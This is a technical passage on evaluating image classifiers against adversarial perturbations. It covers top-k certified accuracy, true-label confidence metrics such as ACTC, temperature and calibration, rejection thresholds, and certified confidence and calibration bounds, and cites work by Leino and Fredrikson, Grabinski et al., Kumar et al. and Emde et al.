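This is 0.97σ more than the usual top-1 radius. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed ResNet-50 in the section on certificates had 37.2% top-1 certified accuracy at radius 1. The larger radius implies that its top-5 certified accuracy is about 37% at radius 1.5, compared with 28.6% for top-1.

Jia and colleagues usually estimate a separate limit for each of the 1,000 classes, allowing each a one-in-a-million chance of error to keep the total chance at 0.1%. This gives better results than the simpler method at small radii but worse results at large ones. Using the public ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.5, they certified 46.6% of ImageNet test images by top-1, 57.8% by top-3 and 62.8% by top-5 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

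Leino and Fredrikson object in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) that this certificate requires the true label, which a deployed system doesn't have. The objection matters less for a benchmark, where the tester knows every label.

A system could instead certify that its set of top five classes stays the same, but this can be harder than certifying the top class. If the fifth and sixth classes are almost tied, a tiny change to the image can swap them even when the top class is secure. Leino and Fredrikson therefore require only that the set of top k classes stays the same for at least one k from 1 to 5.

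In the second column of the seven-class example, B leads A by 0.1, and A leads C by 1.3. Suppose no allowed change can shrink the gap between two logits by more than 1.0. Then B may not stay first, but A and B will remain the top two classes. We can guarantee this without knowing the correct label.

The certificate uses Lipschitz bounds, so it needs only one run of the network instead of runs on many noisy copies of the image. Leino and Fredrikson approximate each layer's Lipschitz constant with an iterative calculation that approaches it from below, so the guarantee depends on running that calculation long enough. They tested on smaller image sets, not the full ImageNet. In their top-5 figures in the table, an image counts as correct only if the true label is in the guaranteed set. They trained separate networks for top-1 and top-5.

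| Images and method | ℓ2 radius | Top-1 certified accuracy | Top-5 certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, smoothing | 0.5 | 46.6% | 62.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, relaxed robustness | 0.141 | 22.4% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-100, relaxed robustness | 0.141 | 28.1% | 36.0% |

The relaxed guarantee can still put unrelated classes in the same set. To prevent this, Leino and Fredrikson also let the developer list which classes may appear together, such as similar animals or objects that often share a picture. On CIFAR-100, they allowed classes to appear together only if they belonged to the same one of the dataset's 20 official categories. Certified accuracy was then 32.3%, which preserved about half of the gain over top-1 without allowing confusions between categories. ImageNet's classes come from the WordNet tree, which could supply similar groups.

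## What does the confidence on the true label add to accuracy?

An attack may sharply reduce a model's confidence on the true label without changing its answer, so measuring this confidence can show damage that doesn't appear in accuracy. But confidence also depends on how the network scales its logits, so lower confidence doesn't always mean a less robust model.

### What confidence implies about rank

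Let p_y be the true-label confidence of a model with 1,000 classes. Because the probabilities add up to 1, two inequalities hold:

- If the true label is outside the top k, at least k other classes have as much probability as it has, so (k + 1) × p_y ≤ 1.
- If the true label comes first, no class has a higher probability, so 1,000 × p_y ≥ 1.

The first inequality gives the thresholds from the first section, 1/2 for top-1 and 1/6 for top-5, and neither can be lowered. For example, a true label with 49.9% confidence ranks second if another class has 50.1%.

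By the second inequality, the lowest confidence that a correct top-1 answer can have is 0.1%. For example, if the true label has 0.11% and the other 999 classes share the rest equally, each of them has just under 0.1% and the answer is correct. A correct top-5 answer has no such minimum, because one wrong class can have almost all of the probability.

The same limits apply to averages. If a is the top-1 accuracy and c is the mean true-label confidence on the same images, then

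a/1,000 ≤ c ≤ a + (1 − a)/2.

A model with 60% accuracy can have a mean confidence on the true label anywhere from 0.06% to 80%. A mean confidence of 70% guarantees a top-1 accuracy of at least 40% and a top-5 accuracy of at least 64%.

These limits also hold for attacked images. However, an attack can't prove top-1 robustness by showing that confidence stays above 1/2 under every allowed change, because it finds only an upper bound on the lowest confidence. Cross-entropy is the natural loss for finding low confidence because it depends only on p_y, whereas the probability margin attack is also designed to raise the probability of a rival class. The images saved by AutoAttack are as unsuitable for measuring the lowest confidence as they are for top-5 scores.

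### Averaging over all images or only over failures

Papers average true-label confidence in two ways. The mean true-label confidence covers all N attacked images:

(1/N) × the sum of p_y over all attacked images.

The average confidence of true class (ACTC) covers only the m images on which the attack succeeded:

(1/m) × the sum of p_y over the misclassified images.

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences, used the average confidence on the true class (ACTC) as one of ten measures of an attack's performance. A low ACTC was meant to show that the attack had moved the image far from its true class. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) included ACTC among 23 measures for evaluating models.

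ACTC cannot exceed 1/2, because every image in the average is misclassified. It can also make the more robust of two models look worse. The table shows a made-up example with the true-label confidence for each of five images after an attack with the same budget.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 80% (correct) | 45% (wrong) |
| Image 2 | 70% (correct) | 40% (wrong) |
| Image 3 | 60% (correct) | 35% (wrong) |
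| Image 4 | 55% (correct) | 30% (wrong) |
| Image 5 | 5% (wrong) | 5% (wrong) |
| Accuracy under attack | 80% | 0% |
| Mean true-label confidence | 54% | 31% |
| ACTC | 5% | 31% |

Model A is at least as confident in the true label as model B on every image, yet its ACTC is much lower. Model A misclassifies only the hardest image, while model B's average includes four images that it narrowly misclassifies. The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. If a stronger attack also barely succeeds on difficult images, those images raise its ACTC and make it look weaker.

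A fair comparison uses the same images for both models, either all of them or only those that both misclassify. In the example, image 5 is the only one that both models misclassify, and they tie on it.

Guo and colleagues define two related measures over successful attacks. The average confidence of adversarial class (ACAC) is the mean probability of the wrong answer. ACAC and ACTC can't sum to more than 1, so a high ACAC means a low ACTC. Noise tolerance estimation is the gap between the probabilities of the wrong answer and the next most likely class. For the golden retriever at ℓ∞ 4/255, the model gives the true label 8.9% and the wrong answer, Labrador, 53.9%, which is 37.7 points above the next most likely class, cocker spaniel.

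The names of such measures can be misleading. Guo and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" to mean the share of images the model gets wrong under white-box attacks, but the share it gets right under black-box attacks.

Carlini (2019), in *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, argues that DEEPSEC's results are misleading because it tested defences on images made to fool undefended models, used faulty implementations that made attacks and defences look less effective than they are, and averaged each defence's results over attacks instead of using the most effective attack.

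These objections apply to confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose three attacks on one image leave the model with 90%, 85% and 5% confidence in the true label. The third attack may well have caused a misclassification, and an attacker needs only one success. The average of 60% obscures this, because a model with 60% confidence in the true label on a single altered image would classify it correctly. Testers should therefore take the lowest confidence for each image before averaging over images.

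### Temperature changes confidence but not rank

A temperature is a positive number that divides every logit before softmax. Rescaling the logits this way can hinder an attack that uses softmax, as the earlier examples showed. It doesn't change the order of the classes, so top-1 and top-5 results stay the same. A low temperature pushes the leading class towards 100%, and a high one pushes all classes towards 0.1%. The table gives the true-label confidence for the golden retriever at three temperatures.

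| Temperature | Original | ℓ∞ change of 1/255 | ℓ∞ change of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.3% | 54.5% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 37.9% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Top-1 correct | yes | yes | no |
| Top-5 correct | yes | yes | yes |

Between the original and the 4/255 change, confidence falls by 92 points at the lowest temperature and by only 7 at the highest. A developer could present the 7-point drop as evidence of robustness, even though all three versions of the network fail on exactly the same images.

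Models therefore need a common scale before their confidences can be compared, and the usual one is calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. For example, it should be right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. To compute it, the tester sorts images into bins by the confidence of the predicted class and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of images.

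Suppose a model has an average confidence of 90% on 80 of 100 images and classifies 85% of them correctly. On the other 20, its average confidence is 40% and it classifies half correctly. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

A developer can improve calibration by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on a separate set of clean images. This makes comparisons fairer, but a model calibrated on clean images does not stay calibrated on attacked ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) also uses the confidence of the predicted class, which is the confidence on the true label only when the prediction is correct.

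### Are robust models less confident?

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. It measured overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong answers. The adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary CIFAR-10 models were often more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

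Most of the 71 models classify CIFAR images. The next table gives top-1 accuracy for the ImageNet models, all tested on 10,000 images with attacks at ℓ∞ 4/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.13% | 0.00% | 11.48% |
| ResNet-50, trained on one-step attacks | 53.83% | 29.43% | 42.26% |
| ResNet-50, trained on many-step attacks (2019) | 62.41% | 35.47% | 54.93% |
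| ResNet-50, trained on many-step attacks (2020) | 63.87% | 42.23% | 56.58% |
| WideResNet-50-2, trained on many-step attacks (2020) | 68.41% | 44.75% | 61.29% |
| ResNet-18, trained on many-step attacks (2020) | 52.50% | 31.92% | 43.81% |

The RobustBench leaders have since overtaken these old models. The five robust models were less overconfident than the ordinary ResNet-50 and had a lower calibration error. On clean images, however, the ordinary network's confidence best predicted whether its answer was right, while under both attacks the WideResNet-50-2's confidence did. Grabinski and colleagues caution that there were too few ImageNet models for a general conclusion.

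They also warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, as it is for every model in the table under PGD. The ordinary ResNet-50 gets every image wrong under PGD, so its ECE is its average confidence in its wrong predictions.

The paper's calibration figures for CIFAR-10 also need caution. It reports an average ECE on clean images of 0.67 for the ordinary models and 0.19 for the robust ones. Most of the ordinary models are about 95% accurate, so even if they were certain of every answer, their confidence would exceed their accuracy by only about 0.05. The paper's definition of ECE includes an exponent that can give more weight to the largest gaps, which may explain the high value.

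Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) used a more common version of ECE in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* and found the opposite on clean images. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 3.70% on ImageNet, and an adversarially trained one had 9.03%. They then attacked both networks at ℓ∞ 2/255, allowing only changes that did not alter the predicted class, so accuracy stayed the same.

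| What the attack does | Calibration error, ordinary ResNet-50 | Calibration error, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lowers confidence in the true label | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raises confidence in the true label | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Lowers confidence in the predicted class | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 23.72% | 0.91% |

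Lowering true-label confidence did the most damage to the ordinary network, because it makes right answers less confident and tends to make wrong ones more confident. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this. However, an attacker with the same budget could do more damage by causing mistakes on most images, as Finlay and Oberman's tests showed.

The last row helps reconcile the two papers. Raising the adversarially trained network's confidence in its own answers almost eliminated its calibration error, so the network must have been underconfident on clean images. A model can therefore be less overconfident than an ordinary one but worse calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues also say that adversarial training does not always improve calibration on clean data.

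### True-label confidence as the budget grows

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, recorded true-label confidence for 6,466 small network designs. They attacked every design with FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack at several ℓ∞ budgets, and saved the average confidence by true class, by predicted class, and separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

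The networks' confidence in the true label fell as the FGSM budget grew from 0.1/255 to 8/255 and beyond, though the plot shows this for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Confidence in correct answers also fell as the budget increased, while confidence in wrong answers rose and then fell. These two trends do not show how confidence changes on any fixed set of images, because the budget affects which images the networks get right. FGSM is also a weak attack, and a stronger one might reduce true-label confidence much further at the same budget.

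The dataset includes results for ImageNet16-120, which differs from the standard ImageNet test in using shrunken pictures in 120 classes. Jung and colleagues found that designs that did well under FGSM on one image set tended to do well on the others, but under the other attacks the correlation between image sets was close to zero or negative. Findings on small images therefore may not hold for ImageNet.

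Much of the evidence on confidence comes from small images. The steady loss of true-label confidence under FGSM is a CIFAR-10 result, and most of Grabinski and colleagues' comparisons between robust and ordinary models also use CIFAR-10. The ImageNet evidence comes from their six ImageNet models and the two networks in the calibration experiment.

### Rejecting uncertain answers

A system can use confidence as a defence by refusing to answer when the predicted class's probability is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using a score where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. An ordinary small ResNet scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.09 under PGD, so its mistakes under attack were nearly always more confident than its correct answers. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored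 0.85 on clean images and 0.96 under PGD.

Under Square Attack, even the ordinary network scored 0.83. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models have adapted too closely to gradient-based attacks, which would explain why their advantage shrinks here. But Square Attack stops when the predicted label changes, so it tends to leave the image close to the decision boundary, where the wrong class leads only slightly. The low confidence may therefore be due more to the attack's stopping rule than to the model.

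The golden retriever shows why rejection needs its own attack. With a threshold of 60%, the model accepts the original picture, where its answer has 69.0%. It rejects the 4/255 change, because Labrador has only 53.9%. An ordinary test would count this as a successful defence. An attacker who knows the threshold would instead search for

the largest p_i(x + δ) over all wrong classes i and all allowed changes δ,

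and would succeed if that probability reached 60%. The attack has to continue after the first misclassification until it can make the wrong answer confident enough.

The attacker may also want the system to reject a correct answer. The 1/255 change does this, since golden retriever still ranks first but with only 37.9% confidence. If testers treated every rejection as harmless, a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. They need to report the share of images that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and rejects, with and without an attack. They also have to set the threshold after fixing the temperature, because at a temperature of 0.5, Labrador would have 85.6% in the 4/255 picture and the model would accept the mistake.

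In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) trained networks for use with a confidence threshold that rejects attacked images. The training target is full confidence in the true label for a clean image, and it moves towards equal probabilities for all classes as the perturbation grows. The aim is to keep confidence low beyond the training budget too, so that the threshold also rejects larger perturbations and those measured in other norms.

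"Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training: Generalizing to Unseen Attacks" trains a model to give low confidence on adversarial images so that they can be rejected. In tests with white-box and black-box attacks that maximise the confidence of a wrong answer, the method was more robust to unfamiliar attacks than ordinary adversarial training. The experiments used MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, so they don't show whether the method works on ImageNet. The results also can't be compared with RobustBench scores, because RobustBench does not let a model reject an image.

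### Certified confidence

Ordinary randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the class that gets the most votes. Each copy counts as one vote, whether the network gives its answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, instead average the softmax probabilities over the copies and prove a limit on how far an attack of bounded size can lower this average.

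Their basic bound puts the average probability of a class, s, into the ordinary smoothing formula in place of its vote share. After any ℓ2 change of length R, the class still has an average of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ).

The worst case is again a flat boundary, with a probability of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Real networks often give probabilities in between, and the bound improves if the proof uses them. Choose levels s_1 < s_2 < … < s_n, and let q_j be the share of noisy copies on which the class has a probability of at least s_j. The average after the change is then at least

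s_1 × Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_1) − R/σ) + (s_2 − s_1) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_2) − R/σ) + … + (s_n − s_{n−1}) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_n) − R/σ).

Suppose the model gives golden retriever 90% confidence on half of the noisy copies and 60% on the other half, for an average of 75%. For a change of length σ, the basic bound allows the average to fall to 37%. The improved bound uses the fact that every copy got at least 60%, so the average can fall only to 0.6 + 0.3 × Φ(−1), or about 65%. This is over 50%, so golden retriever provably remains the top class.

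The example ignores sampling error. In practice, the tester lowers every q_j by √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), where m is the number of noisy copies and α is the allowed chance of error. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the reduction is about 0.006. This correction matters most when the copies agree. If every copy gave a class exactly 55% confidence and the tester knew this for certain, the method would guarantee an average of 55% at any distance. With the correction and σ = 0.25, it guarantees an average above 1/2 only up to a radius of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the basic bound.

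Kumar and colleagues also certify the average margin between the class's probability and the highest probability of any other class. A positive average margin proves that the class stays first, even if its average probability is below 1/2. Using the margin certified slightly more images than using the 1/2 threshold.

The ImageNet experiment used Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The improved bound certified clearly more images than the basic one, for example at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. The ordinary certified radius had little correlation with the softmax score. Many images had a large radius and a low score, which can happen when the network predicts the same class for nearly all the noisy copies but with little confidence. A large certified radius therefore doesn't show that the network is sure of its answer.

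Temperature can change the top-1 answer when probabilities are averaged over several noisy copies of an image, although it doesn't change the ranking of classes in a single network output. Suppose class A has 51% on two noisy copies and 1% on a third, and class B has the rest. A wins the vote by two to one, but B has the higher average, at 66%. As the temperature approaches zero, each copy's leading class approaches 100%, so the average approaches each class's share of the vote and A wins.

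### Certified calibration

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a certified confidence may still be badly calibrated. Emde and colleagues use limits on each image's confidence to calculate how badly calibrated a whole set of predictions could become under attack. They consider only attacks too small to change a certified answer.

One measure is the top-label Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted class's confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the worst case, every right answer drops to its lowest certified confidence and every wrong answer rises to its highest. If a model gives a right answer with 90% confidence and a wrong one with 60%, its Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2, or 0.185. If certificates limit the first confidence to at least 70% and the second to at most 80%, the score under attack is at most (0.3²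 + 0.8²)/2, or 0.365.

ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score because a small change in confidence can move an image into another bin, and overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others in the same bin. Emde and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for the combination of confidences and bins that gives the largest ECE. The program may miss the true maximum, so its result, which they call an approximate certificate, is only an estimated bound. The Brier bound, by contrast, follows directly from the certified confidence limits.

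The worst-case Brier score and worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) were tested on 500 ImageNet images with smoothed ResNet-50 networks. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, the worst-case Brier score was about twice the original score for networks with little smoothing noise, and less than 50% above the original for networks with more noise. The search for the worst ECE found values up to about 0.2 higher than a simpler gradient search did, so a weak search can understate the worst case by that much.

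These scores cover only images whose predicted class has a certificate at the given radius. As the radius grows, more images drop out, so scores at different radii describe different sets of images. ACTC has the same selection problem, so certified accuracy should appear beside the calibration score.

An attacker can affect a model's calibration and its certificates even when its labels are certified. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) tested a smoothed ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 images that an attacker had altered without changing the predicted label. Average certified accuracy was 74% on the original images, 59% after attacks that lowered confidence and 76% after attacks that raised it.

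Emde and colleagues also trained networks against attacks on calibration. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 1, this reduced the estimated worst-case ECE from 56.36% to 47.08% among models with 35% to 38% certified accuracy. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1% to 2%.
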